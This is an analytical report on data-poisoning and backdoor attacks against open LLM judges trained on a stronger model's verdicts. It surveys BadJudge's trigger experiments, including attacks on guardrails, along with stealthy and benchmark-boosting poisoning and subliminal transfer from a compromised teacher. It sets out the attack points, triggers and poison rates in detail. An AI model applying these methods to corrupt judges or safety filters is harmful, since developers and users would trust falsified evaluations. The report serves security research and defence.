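# Poisoning the datasets that train AI judges on a stronger model's verdicts

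## How open judges are trained on a stronger model's verdicts

A judge is a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Developers use judges in place of human raters to compare chatbots on benchmarks, filter training data and supply the reward when training a new model. Many judges that anyone can download were trained on a dataset that a stronger model wrote, in which each sample answer has a score and a short assessment.

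Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Several teams may train on the same public judge dataset, so one alteration could affect many judges and the models those judges help to train. How easily that could happen depends on what the datasets contain and how many people handle them.

### What a judge does

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge as a function:

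$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ samples to assess, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some worked examples), $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $R$ is the result. With one sample, the judge works pointwise and gives an absolute score, such as 3 out of 5. With two, it works pairwise and picks the better one. With more, it ranks them.

Most judges also give reasons. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, split the output into a critique, which is the written assessment, and a final judgment, which this report calls the verdict. The rubric is the set of written criteria the judge applies.

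A judge becomes a reward model when its scores serve as the training signal for another model. The traditional reward model outputs a bare number $r$ for each response. Its developers fit it to pairs in which one response, $y^+$, is known to be better than the other, $y^-$, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that the better one wins:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}$$

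A generative reward model writes its assessment as text and then gives the verdict. The same model can judge other models in an evaluation and reward them in training. *How2Everything*, a 2026 project on step-by-step instructions, used a single 8-billion-parameter judge to rank models on a benchmark and then to reward three models in training. Those three models' benchmark scores rose by 10 to 13 points. A model in training drifts towards whatever its judge rewards, so flaws in the judge affect the model too.

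### Why developers copy a frontier model

Human ratings are expensive. *How2Everything* (2026) reports a cost of 3,600 dollars for three annotators to check 200 procedures for critical failures, or 18 dollars a procedure. GPT-5 could check 7,000 procedures for about 15 dollars, roughly a fifth of a cent each. The annotators also did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.273 in an early pilot and rose to 0.593 with better instructions and screening. GPT-5 matched the annotators' majority verdict 83.0% of the time, a little below the 84.7% to 88.5% rate at which individual annotators agreed with their colleagues.

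*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gave reasons for training a second model to imitate a frontier model's ratings, and later work still repeats them. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model, and its owner can change it without notice, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. Closed models were also expensive to use. Evaluating four models in four sizes on 1,000 items with GPT-4 could cost over 2,000 dollars.

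Prices have fallen a lot since then, but a judge that checks every step of an automated system, or every attempt in a training run, still has to be fast and readily available. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained small judges for six yes-or-no criteria. The judges averaged 90.4 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both answers equal weight, against 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best frontier model in the comparison. The small judges had been trained on examples from the same sources as the test and the frontier models had not, so the result is about narrow specialisation, which is often what a developer wants.

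Developers usually train open judges by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes four steps for judges: the developer collects prompts and responses, has the teacher write scores and reasons for them, fine-tunes the student on the result, and checks the student against human ratings not used in training. For its judge, *How2Everything* used GPT-5 as the teacher and Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, as the student. After training on 73,000 annotations, the student agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of the human-labelled examples and with the human majority on 80.5%.

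A student also copies its teacher's faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a judge with a single teacher inherits that teacher's biases, such as a preference for long answers. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern about inaccurate critiques from GPT-4 in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*. Nobody planted these faults, but they show that flaws in the training data already pass to the student, which is what a poisoning attack would need.

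### The Feedback Collection

The practice developed in 2023. PandaLM, an early open judge, was trained on some 300,000 evaluations by GPT-3.5. Kim and colleagues then made the Feedback Collection, a dataset for training a judge to apply any rubric a user supplied, almost entirely with GPT-4.

The researchers first wrote 50 detailed rubrics themselves. They then showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, chosen at random, and asked for a new one. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics, and ten rounds of this produced about 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions of the kind a user might type, 20,000 in total, and a reference answer worth full marks for each instruction. Finally, it wrote five responses to every instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback on each. This produced 100,000 responses, 20,000 at each score.

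In the last step, the script fixed a score in advance and asked GPT-4 to write a response that would earn it, together with feedback ending in a set phrase that states the score. The researchers wanted an even spread of scores, and they also matched each response's length to that of the reference answer so that the judge would not learn to reward length. The drawback is that the script, not GPT-4, chose the scores. When the researchers had GPT-4 grade test items made in the same way, its scores correlated with the preassigned ones at only about 0.74.

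The record below is invented, but it has the fields of a real one.

| Field | Invented content | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | My savings account has a 30-day notice period and I need the money for a car next week. What should I do? | Input |
| Response to evaluate | A notice period is the time between asking for a withdrawal and receiving it. Yours is 30 days. Contact your bank to discuss the options. | Input |
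| Rubric: criterion | Does the reply explain a financial term so that a newcomer can act on it? | Input |
| Rubric: score descriptions | 1: leaves the term unexplained. 2: explains it wrongly or in jargon. 3: explains it correctly but not what follows for the user. 4: says what follows, with a gap. 5: explains the term and what to do next. | Input |
| Reference answer (score 5) | A notice period is how far ahead you must tell the bank before you take money out. With 30 days' notice the money will come too late for the car, unless the bank allows early withdrawal for a fee. Ring them today and ask what the fee is. | Input |
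| Critique | The definition is correct and plain. The reply never points out that the money will arrive too late, and "discuss the options" gives the user nothing to ask for. So the overall score is 3. | Output |
| Verdict | 3 | Output |

The student learns to produce the output fields from the input fields, with the critique before the verdict. Only the output counts towards the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A poisoned record would therefore have its trigger somewhere in the input and the attacker's intended behaviour in the output.

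Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, on these records and called the result Prometheus. The larger version's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. That comparison used 45 test items and excluded mathematics and coding. When the researchers trained the smaller version on scores alone, without the critiques, its scores' correlation with the preassigned scores in their own test set fell from 0.860 to 0.668.

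### Judge datasets since 2023

Much of the first generation of open judges was trained on output from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Of the fourteen open judges that Zangooei and colleagues list, seven were trained at least partly this way. Newer datasets use newer teacher models, sometimes more than one. For *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges for 72 languages on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and used GPT-4.1 to write rubrics where the source data had none.

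| Work | Teacher | Size | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2023) | GPT-4 | 100,000 records | Llama-2-Chat 7B, 13B |
| Anugraha and colleagues (2025) | GPT-OSS-120B; GPT-4.1 for missing rubrics | 100,000 records | mainly Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B |
| *How2Everything* (2026) | GPT-5 | 73,000 annotations | Qwen3 8B |
| Zangooei and colleagues (2026) | DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 | 13,156 examples over six criteria | Qwen3-8B |

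Some collections focus on rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-Mini write rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite use them to judge pairs of responses, then trained Qwen3 students on both the rubrics and the judgements. *RubricHub* (2026) contains about 110,000 questions with rubrics in five domains, and more than a quarter of the questions are medical. Some students are reward models rather than judges that write text. *RM-Distiller* (2026) distils GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B into a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which it then uses to train another model.

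Some developers train a judge mainly on critiques it writes itself. Xu and colleagues assembled 2.5 million samples, including 1.4 million from existing datasets annotated by people and frontier models. Their judge writes four critiques for each sample, and they train it on one that reached the recorded verdict. Zangooei and colleagues also prefer the student's own reasons and use the teacher's only when the student cannot reach the right answer. Training on the student's own writing would keep out anything hidden in the teacher's wording, but it may not keep out a false verdict, because the recorded verdict determines which critiques are kept.

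Lan and colleagues instead tried to reduce their reliance on a single teacher model. They collected critiques from four models for each of 32,100 responses. GPT-4 then sorted the good points from the bad and wrote the final critique, so every record still depended on one model's judgment.

### The vocabulary of a backdoor

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a number, a writing style or something subtler. Four quantities describe an attack on a judge, and an invented example shows how they relate.

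Suppose an attacker alters 200 of the 10,000 records in a judge dataset, a poison rate of 2%, so that responses containing an unusual word, the trigger, receive a score of 5. A developer trains a judge on the data. A tester then adds the trigger to 500 poor responses, and the judge gives 450 of them a 5, an attack success rate of 90%. Without the trigger, the judge gives a 5 to only 10 of the 500, or 2%, so the trigger raises the rate by 88 points. The tester also tries 1,000 ordinary responses without the trigger. The judge agrees with human raters on 805 of them, a clean accuracy of 80.5%. A judge trained on clean data agrees on 810, or 81.0%, a difference small enough to be mistaken for chance.

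A developer who ran only the ordinary test would ship this judge. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) test every model twice on the same prompts, once with the trigger and once without. The behaviour they plant is refusal. The teacher declines to help when the trigger appears and otherwise answers normally. Their work concerns general language models, but the same test applies to judges unchanged. However, the tester must know the trigger, and someone who buys or downloads a judge normally does not.

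### Text distillation and logit distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a teacher about to write a score gives a probability of 0.60 to "4", 0.35 to "3" and 0.05 to "5", and then writes "4". A student can learn from the written "4" alone or from all the probabilities.

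In text distillation, which papers call sequence distillation, the student sees only what the teacher wrote. Training raises the probability that the student $S$ gives to each token $y_t$ of the teacher's text, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In logit distillation the student tries to match the teacher $T$ over the whole vocabulary at every position. A common form of the loss sums over every possible token $v$:

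$$L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The second loss conveys far more about the teacher, including how likely it was to write something else. It requires the teacher's probabilities, which a developer has when running the teacher in house but seldom has in full when paying for a commercial service.

Training a judge on a published dataset is text distillation. The records contain only words and a score, so someone who downloads them can't recover the 0.35 probability that the stronger model gave to a "3" it didn't choose. Anugraha and colleagues train their judges with the text loss above. The distinction matters for the evidence on poisoning because Mansurov and colleagues, among others, measure both kinds of distillation, and evidence that a backdoor passes to the student through probabilities doesn't show that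 it can do so through a downloaded dataset.

### Where corruption can enter

A record passes through several hands between the teacher and the finished judge. An attacker could reach it at five points.

1. The teacher. Someone may have planted a backdoor in the model before the dataset builder sent the first request. Mansurov and colleagues treat this as a supply-chain problem, since the builder receives ordinary-looking text and knows nothing of how the teacher came by its habits. A builder who runs an open-weight teacher such as GPT-OSS-120B must also be sure of having the genuine weights.

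2. The service that relays the teacher's answers. Researchers often reach several companies' models through one intermediary. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all by way of a relay called OpenRouter. Nothing in the study hints at tampering. Still, a service in that position handles each request and each answer, and a dishonest one could substitute another model or change a verdict on its way back.

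3. The generation script. This code chooses the prompts, and in the Feedback Collection it chose the scores as well. It also decides what to throw away. Anugraha and colleagues had 441,199 examples after filtering and kept 100,000. Whoever controls such a selection can tilt a dataset without writing a word of it.

4. The hosted file. Liu and colleagues publish their data on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. An intruder with access to a publisher's account could replace records there after the builder had finished every check.

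5. Later copies and mixtures. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) takes 20,000 pairs from the Prometheus and JudgeLM data and relabels them with small programs, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a new benchmark from OpenRubrics. Every such copy is a new file with new maintainers. Relabelling would remove a false verdict from the original but leave an altered response where it was.

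When the teacher model itself is compromised, the dataset is still a faithful copy of what the teacher wrote. The attacker does not choose the individual records. If the builder's prompts never contain the trigger, the attack works only if the teacher's ordinary text somehow passes the planted behaviour on to the judge. Comparing the dataset with an earlier version won't reveal the attack, because no clean version ever existed.

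With an edited dataset, the teacher is uncompromised, but someone changes the records afterwards, in the script, the hosted file or a copy. This attacker chooses the trigger, the false verdict and the poison rate directly, and the text contains a link between trigger and verdict that a student can learn. Anyone who kept the original file can find the edit by comparing the two versions. A dishonest relay can give the builder a compromised teacher by substituting a backdoored model, or an edited dataset by rewriting answers in transit. If it rewrites answers, only the relay has the clean original.

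## The view that editing a public judge dataset is enough to plant a trigger

On this view, an attacker who can edit a public judge dataset can plant a backdoor in any judge later trained on it by adding a trigger to some of the responses and raising their scores. The attacker doesn't need to compromise the teacher model.

The main evidence is an experiment on the data used to train Prometheus. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the Feedback Collection and the Preference Collection, a similar dataset in which the judge picks the better of two responses. They then trained judges on the altered data and measured how far the scores moved.

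### The design of the experiment

Tong and colleagues imagined a company that wants its chatbot to win a comparison run by a judge. The company has to teach the judge to reward a trigger and get its chatbot to produce that trigger.

The researchers fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 100,000 records to serve as the judge. They trained the chatbot, Meta's Llama-3-8B, on conversations that all contained the trigger, until every answer included it.

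The three triggers tested were a rare word at the start of a response, a biblical style, and an uncommon grammatical pattern. A paraphrasing model rewrote responses in the biblical style, and a different paraphrasing program rewrote sentences to fit the grammatical pattern. The rare word is easy to spot and served mainly to test the idea, while the style and grammar triggers are closer to what a careful attacker would use.

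The edits were crude. In the printed examples, they add a trigger to the response and change the score to 5, but leave the reasons in the critique unchanged. The same edit to the invented savings-account record above would leave criticism of the reply's omissions followed by full marks.

To test a judge, the researchers had the chatbot answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a standard set for comparing chatbots, and asked the judge to score each answer from 1 to 5. Attack success was the share of answers containing the trigger that got a 5. They measured clean accuracy by comparing the judge's scores for answers without the trigger with scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rather than with human ratings. With 80 questions, one answer moves either figure by 1.25 percentage points. Attack success includes 5s that the answers deserved, so it means little without the same figure for an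 unpoisoned judge.

### Three levels of access

Tong and colleagues ran the attack at three levels, which differ in whether the attacker controls the inputs, the labels (here, the verdicts) and the choice of records to alter.

- Minimal access covers inputs only. The researchers call it web poisoning and have in mind a person who posts text online that later ends up in a training set, where somebody else scores it. To imitate this, they added the trigger only to responses that already had a 5.
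- Partial access adds the verdicts. The example is a dishonest annotator who writes and scores records but can't decide which ones go into training. The researchers picked records at random, added the trigger and gave every one of them a 5.
- Full access adds the choice of records. The researchers call it weight poisoning, after an attacker who publishes a finished judge with the backdoor already inside. They altered only records with a score below 5, so that every edit taught the judge to overrule the content of the response.

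The table shows the results at a poison rate of 10%. "Before" is the figure for an unpoisoned judge, whose clean accuracy was 42.5%.

| Access | Trigger | Mean score, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rare word | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0.0% → 1.25% | 55.0% |
| Minimal | Biblical style | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Minimal | Grammar | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 51.2% |
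| Partial | Rare word | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0.0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Partial | Biblical style | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Partial | Grammar | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0.0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Full | Rare word | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0.0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Full | Biblical style | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Full | Grammar | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |

With full access and the rare word, the poisoned judge gave a 5 to 75 of the 80 answers. The answers were poor, averaging 1.61 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.51 from the unpoisoned judge.

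With minimal access, only one answer in 80 got a 5. The paper's abstract mentions a 20% score inflation at this level, which seems to refer to the rare word raising the mean by about one point on a five-point scale. The other two triggers slightly lowered the mean. The effect was probably weak because, when a response deserves a 5, the judge can learn to predict that score from the quality of the answer alone, without using the trigger.

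The researchers also tried the reverse attack, in which the trigger makes the judge give a competitor's chatbot the lowest score, a 1. With full access, 96% to 100% of the answers got a 1. The unpoisoned judge already gave a 1 to between 61% and 81% of the answers in these tests, so the poisoning had a smaller effect than the first figures suggest. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into the competitor's model, for example by tricking the competitor into using tampered weights.

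### Which level fits someone who edits a hosted file

Tong and colleagues' definition of full access requires only control over inputs, verdicts and the choice of records, and someone who can rewrite a hosted judge dataset has all three. They describe full access as impractical and associate it with tampered weights, hacking and sabotage inside a company. But in their experiment, they changed the records and then trained the judge in the ordinary way, without tampering with its weights directly.

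It therefore seems reasonable to treat the full-access results as the results for a dataset editor. This is an inference from the definitions, since Tong and colleagues did not test a hosted file as a separate case. It also assumes that the developer trains on the file largely unchanged. Taking a random sample would leave the poison rate about the same, because sampling removes clean and poisoned records in similar proportions. Mixing the file with an equal amount of clean data would halve the rate. A quality filter could remove a much larger share of the poisoned records than of the clean ones, or hardly any of the poisoned ones.

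It is unclear how much the choice of records adds to the attack's success. In the partial-access test, the researchers put the trigger in about 10,000 records and gave all of them a 5. One in five already had a 5, so the edits changed roughly 8,000 verdicts. The rare-word trigger then succeeded 25.0% of the time. Yet in a separate full-access test at a poison rate of 1%, about 1,000 changed verdicts produced a success rate of more than 75%. It is hard to see why eight times as many false verdicts would make the attack weaker. The biblical-style trigger did better with partial access than with full access.

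Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack is more severe when the attacker has more access. Their results support this for control over verdicts, at least when the attacker wants a top score for their own chatbot. The gap between partial and full access may partly reflect variation between training runs. If so, an editor might lose little by altering records at random.

### How few records the attacker needs

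The main text of *BadJudge* reports an attack success rate of 81.2% and a rise in the mean score from 1.4 to 4.6 with full access, the rare word as the trigger, and a poison rate of 1%. Poisoning 1% of a dataset of 100,000 records takes 1,000 edits, which a script could make in seconds.

An appendix table that should describe the same runs gives somewhat different figures, with attack success at 76.3% and the mean score rising from 2.03 to 4.54. The attack works on either set of figures, but the two sets differ on how well it stays hidden. Clean accuracy fell by about 5 points according to the main text, but from 45.0% to 22.5% according to the table. A developer with a clean judge for comparison would probably notice the larger drop.

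| Poison rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.3% | 45.0% → 22.5% |
| 2% | 67.5% | 45.0% → 23.75% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 45.0% → 35.0% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 45.0% → 45.0% |
| 20% | 97.5% | 45.0% → 27.5% |

Altering 1,000 records did more damage to ordinary scoring than altering 10,000, for no obvious reason. The pattern looks like noise, although it could also mean a judge needs a certain number of examples to learn that the trigger alone gets the 5. The table can't show whether a dataset ten times as large would need ten times as many edits. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that, for language models in general, it would not.

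### Other models and other parts of the record

The attack also works on models other than Mistral's. With full access, the rare word and a 10% poison rate, Tong and colleagues got similar results from Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success was 90.0% for Qwen and 78.75% for Llama. Clean accuracy was already low, at 27.5% for Qwen and 36.25% for Llama, and poisoning did not change it. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size of many judges that developers train today, but they are from an older generation.

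The trigger can also be in the instruction or the rubric instead of the response. Attack success was 60.0% with the rare word in the instruction and 67.5% with it in the rubric. In the rubric case, the mean score was 4.44 and clean accuracy was 43.75%, slightly above the starting level.

These triggers would suit different attackers. The company under evaluation controls its own responses, but someone else usually writes the questions and the rubric. A trigger in the rubric would also raise the scores of all responses, including competitors', so it would be of little use for winning a contest and more useful to someone who wants a safety or quality check to pass everything. Rubrics are also shared publicly on their own, so a developer could unknowingly copy one that contains a trigger.

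A rubric can mislead a judge without any backdoor. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes edits to a rubric's wording that shift a judge's preferences on chosen subjects while its benchmark results stay stable. Al Masoud and colleagues' review of judge security reports that such edits lowered accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness tasks and 27.9% on harmlessness tasks. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, but has to change the rubric the judge uses. An attacker who poisons a dataset edits it once and can exploit the change later wherever somebody uses a judge trained on it.

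### Judges that compare two responses

The pairwise results are weaker than the headline suggests. For these tests, Tong and colleagues trained the judge on the Preference Collection and compared the attacker's chatbot with Gemma-9b-it, an open model from Google. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, the judge preferred the attacker's chatbot 95.0% of the time, up from 22.5%.

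Clean accuracy, however, fell from 78.75% to 53.8%. That is close to the 50% a coin toss would score if each side won equally often, though the researchers call the drop slight. A developer who ran a basic test probably wouldn't release such a judge. With partial access, the attack failed. Clean accuracy fell to 43.8%, and the judge chose the attacker's chatbot slightly less often than before.

Biblical style and unusual grammar did not work in pairwise judging at any level of access. With full access, the attacker's chatbot won 10.0% of the time with biblical style and 6.25% with unusual grammar, down from 21.2% before the attack. These triggers would be the hardest for a person to notice, and they worked well when the judge scored one response at a time. Tong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

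### Safety filters and search

Two further tests used models that judge text for a narrower purpose. The first was a guardrail, a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe before a chatbot sees them. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of Llama-3.1-1B-Guard, and the share of unsafe prompts that it labelled as safe rose from 45.03% to 82.87%. The second figure comes from the paper's results table, but the abstract gives 89% and one passage in the text gives 83.9%. The guardrail was already unreliable before the attack, so the backdoor accounts for about 38 points of the final rate.

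Still, this is the best evidence in the paper that a backdoor can stay hidden. Clean accuracy was 92.72% before the attack and 92.74% after it, so a developer who tested the guardrail on ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong.

The second test used a reranker, which sets the order in which a system reads the documents it has found. The researchers added the rare word to 20,000 of 200,000 training passages. Across 6,980 queries, the poisoned model ranked the attacker's document first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.687% for a clean one. This model was BERT, a much smaller and older type of language model that does not write critiques, so the result is weaker evidence about open judges than the guardrail test.

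### What the attack depends on

The attacker needs a way to get the trigger into the text the judge reads. In the main experiment, this required a second poisoned model. A company can train its own chatbot however it likes, but a product that begins every answer with a stray word, or that talks like the Bible, would soon attract attention. This is much easier for a person who submits a single text, such as an essay, a job application or a piece of code, because they could type the trigger themselves.

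The claim that the backdoor is hard to notice is less well supported than the claim that it works. Before any poisoning, the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 34 of 80 answers, or 42.5%. Agreement required an exact match, so a 3 where GPT-4o-mini gave a 4 counted as a complete miss, and random guessing among the five scores would reach 20%. With such a low baseline and so few questions, it is difficult to tell harmless variation from real damage.

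In the nine attacks designed to raise the attacker's score, changes in clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 12.5 points to a loss of 18.7. All nine attacks on a competitor reduced clean accuracy, by almost 10 points on average. The figures in the main table give an overall average loss of about 5.6 points, although the paper's text reports 2.56. The experiment doesn't settle whether a backdoor would be harder to detect in a better judge or easier to detect with a better test.

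The small test also limits what comparisons between triggers can show. For 75 successes out of 80, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%, so the rare word clearly had a large effect. Differences between rows are much less certain. For Biblical style, the mean score before the attack was 1.55, 2.38 and 1.77 at the three access levels, even though access affects only the poisoned judge. Tong and colleagues say they averaged the main results over three random seeds (different starting points for training). Yet every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 80, and averages of three runs would rarely all do that.

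Tong and colleagues report that a simple defence, averaging the weights of two judges, removed the rare-word backdoor when the judge scored one response at a time. Editing a dataset may therefore plant a trigger that weight averaging later removes.

### Evidence since *BadJudge*

Nobody appears to have published a replication of *BadJudge*. For a review dated April 2026, Al Masoud and colleagues searched 863 works and selected 45, of which *BadJudge* is the only one that plants a backdoor through a judge's training data. The review repeats the paper's main figures, including the 89% from its abstract, but does not test them.

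The closest newer experiment involves safety labels. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to benchmark methods for finding backdoors. Some of the models labelled prompts "safe" or "unsafe" in one word, and the trigger made them label harmful prompts as safe. Most of the models had a poison rate of 10%, and others had a rate of 1% or 5%.

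Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean model for each combination of settings. Their training data included harmful prompts with and without the trigger, so that only the trigger would change the answer. Across the benchmark, they report high attack success and negligible losses on ordinary tasks, though some poisoned models behaved oddly on tests of truthfulness. This supports the guardrail result in *BadJudge* with many more models and a wider range of sizes. But these models produced only a one-word label. They did not apply a rubric, write a critique or choose between two answers, which is most of what an open judge does.

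There is also evidence from reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had trained on preference data with a 10% poison rate. Adding a single word to the end of the prompt can make the model score the worse of two responses higher. The study concentrates on pairs where the trigger had this effect, so it does not show how often the trigger works. The model also outputs only a number, and a judge that writes out its reasons first might behave differently.

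One objection to *BadJudge* is that its most effective trigger would look strange to anyone who read the data. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent choose ordinary phrases that suit the subject, write the poisoned records and discard any that seemed unnatural. One of their three tasks was peer review, where a phrase in the request made the model write a more favourable or more hostile review. Over the whole study, which included GPT-4o and open models, they report success rates above 90% with only 200 poisoned records.

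The attack was less reliable with fewer poisoned records. On a task where the trigger made a model recommend a particular brand, poisoning 10 records, or 1% of the training set, gave success rates of 31% to 61% across three open models. With 200 records, or 20%, all three were above 94%. The result suggests that a dataset editor could avoid conspicuous words without making the attack much less effective, although the task was recommending a brand rather than judging.

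An editor also needs developers to choose the poisoned dataset. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed poisoned data to also raise a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks. At poison rates of 2% to 10%, all 30 combinations they tested raised the benchmark score, and attack success ranged from 82.33% to 100%. In some of these tests, the attacker supplied only a training dataset and did not change the benchmark.

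One of the tasks resembles judging. The model had to label social media posts as positive, neutral or negative, and the poisoned data taught it to call posts about AI negative. The trigger was the subject of the post, so there was no special word to find. A judge with a similar backdoor could mark down every answer on a chosen subject, and the attacker would not need to insert anything into the answers.

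For two of the three tasks, including this one, Wu and colleagues measured benchmark gains by comparing the poisoned model with the same model before any extra training. Clean data might have raised the score as much or more. A developer who had only the poisoned dataset would still see an improvement and might well keep the dataset, but one with several to choose from might pick another.

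## The view that a compromised teacher can pass on what no reader can see

An edited judge dataset contains something a careful reader could find, such as an odd word or a critical assessment followed by full marks. On another view, the gravest case is a compromised teacher, because each record it writes looks sound but the records together shift the student's judgments. The dataset builder would know where the data came from but would have no obviously bad record to delete.

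The evidence comes from experiments on general language models. None of these experiments involved training a judge on a teacher's critiques, so any conclusion about judges is an inference.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and later papers follow their procedure closely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in four steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

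1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) telling it to love an animal, such as cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on what is left, which was 10,000 lists in Nief and colleagues' version. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt.
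4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it names the teacher's.

When the animal was the wolf and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B was both teacher and student, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under Qwen's default system prompt. It reached 97.9% when the student's system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues had other language models look for the trait in the data, but those models could not find it.

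The main limit was that teacher and student had to start from the same base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, note that the effect fell almost to zero when Qwen learned from data written by GPT-4o. This limit would protect most of the open judges described earlier, which are typically Qwen or Llama models taught by a GPT or DeepSeek model.

### Disputed explanations

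Researchers disagree about how a list of numbers can convey a liking for owls. The mechanism matters for judges because it affects whether a trait can pass between unrelated models and which kinds of training can transmit it.

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so that training a model to write "087" more often also makes it more likely to write "owl". Hadley and Gultepe recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that Schrodi and colleagues later showed the effect doesn't need this entanglement. Schrodi's team traced most of the effect to a small fraction of positions in the data, where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens.

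Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a steering vector. This is a fixed direction that, when added to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), pushes its behaviour towards a trait. They ran the original model on the same prompts $x$ with the animal-loving system prompt and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in its activations $h$:

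$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

They then found that fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. When they removed that vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The vector's strength also helped predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. On this account, the teacher and student models have to match because different models represent the same concept with different directions.

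Hadley and Gultepe think the link between the animal and the numbers is an accident of the model's weights. If the link were meaningful, a teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The student can pick up the preference from the numbers only if its weights contain the same accidents.

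The two papers disagree about the steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found one in students whose teachers they had steered with a vector. Students whose teachers were given a system prompt instead acquired the preference at least as well but showed no such vector. The two teams used different models and built their vectors from different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust in the first place. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

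$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

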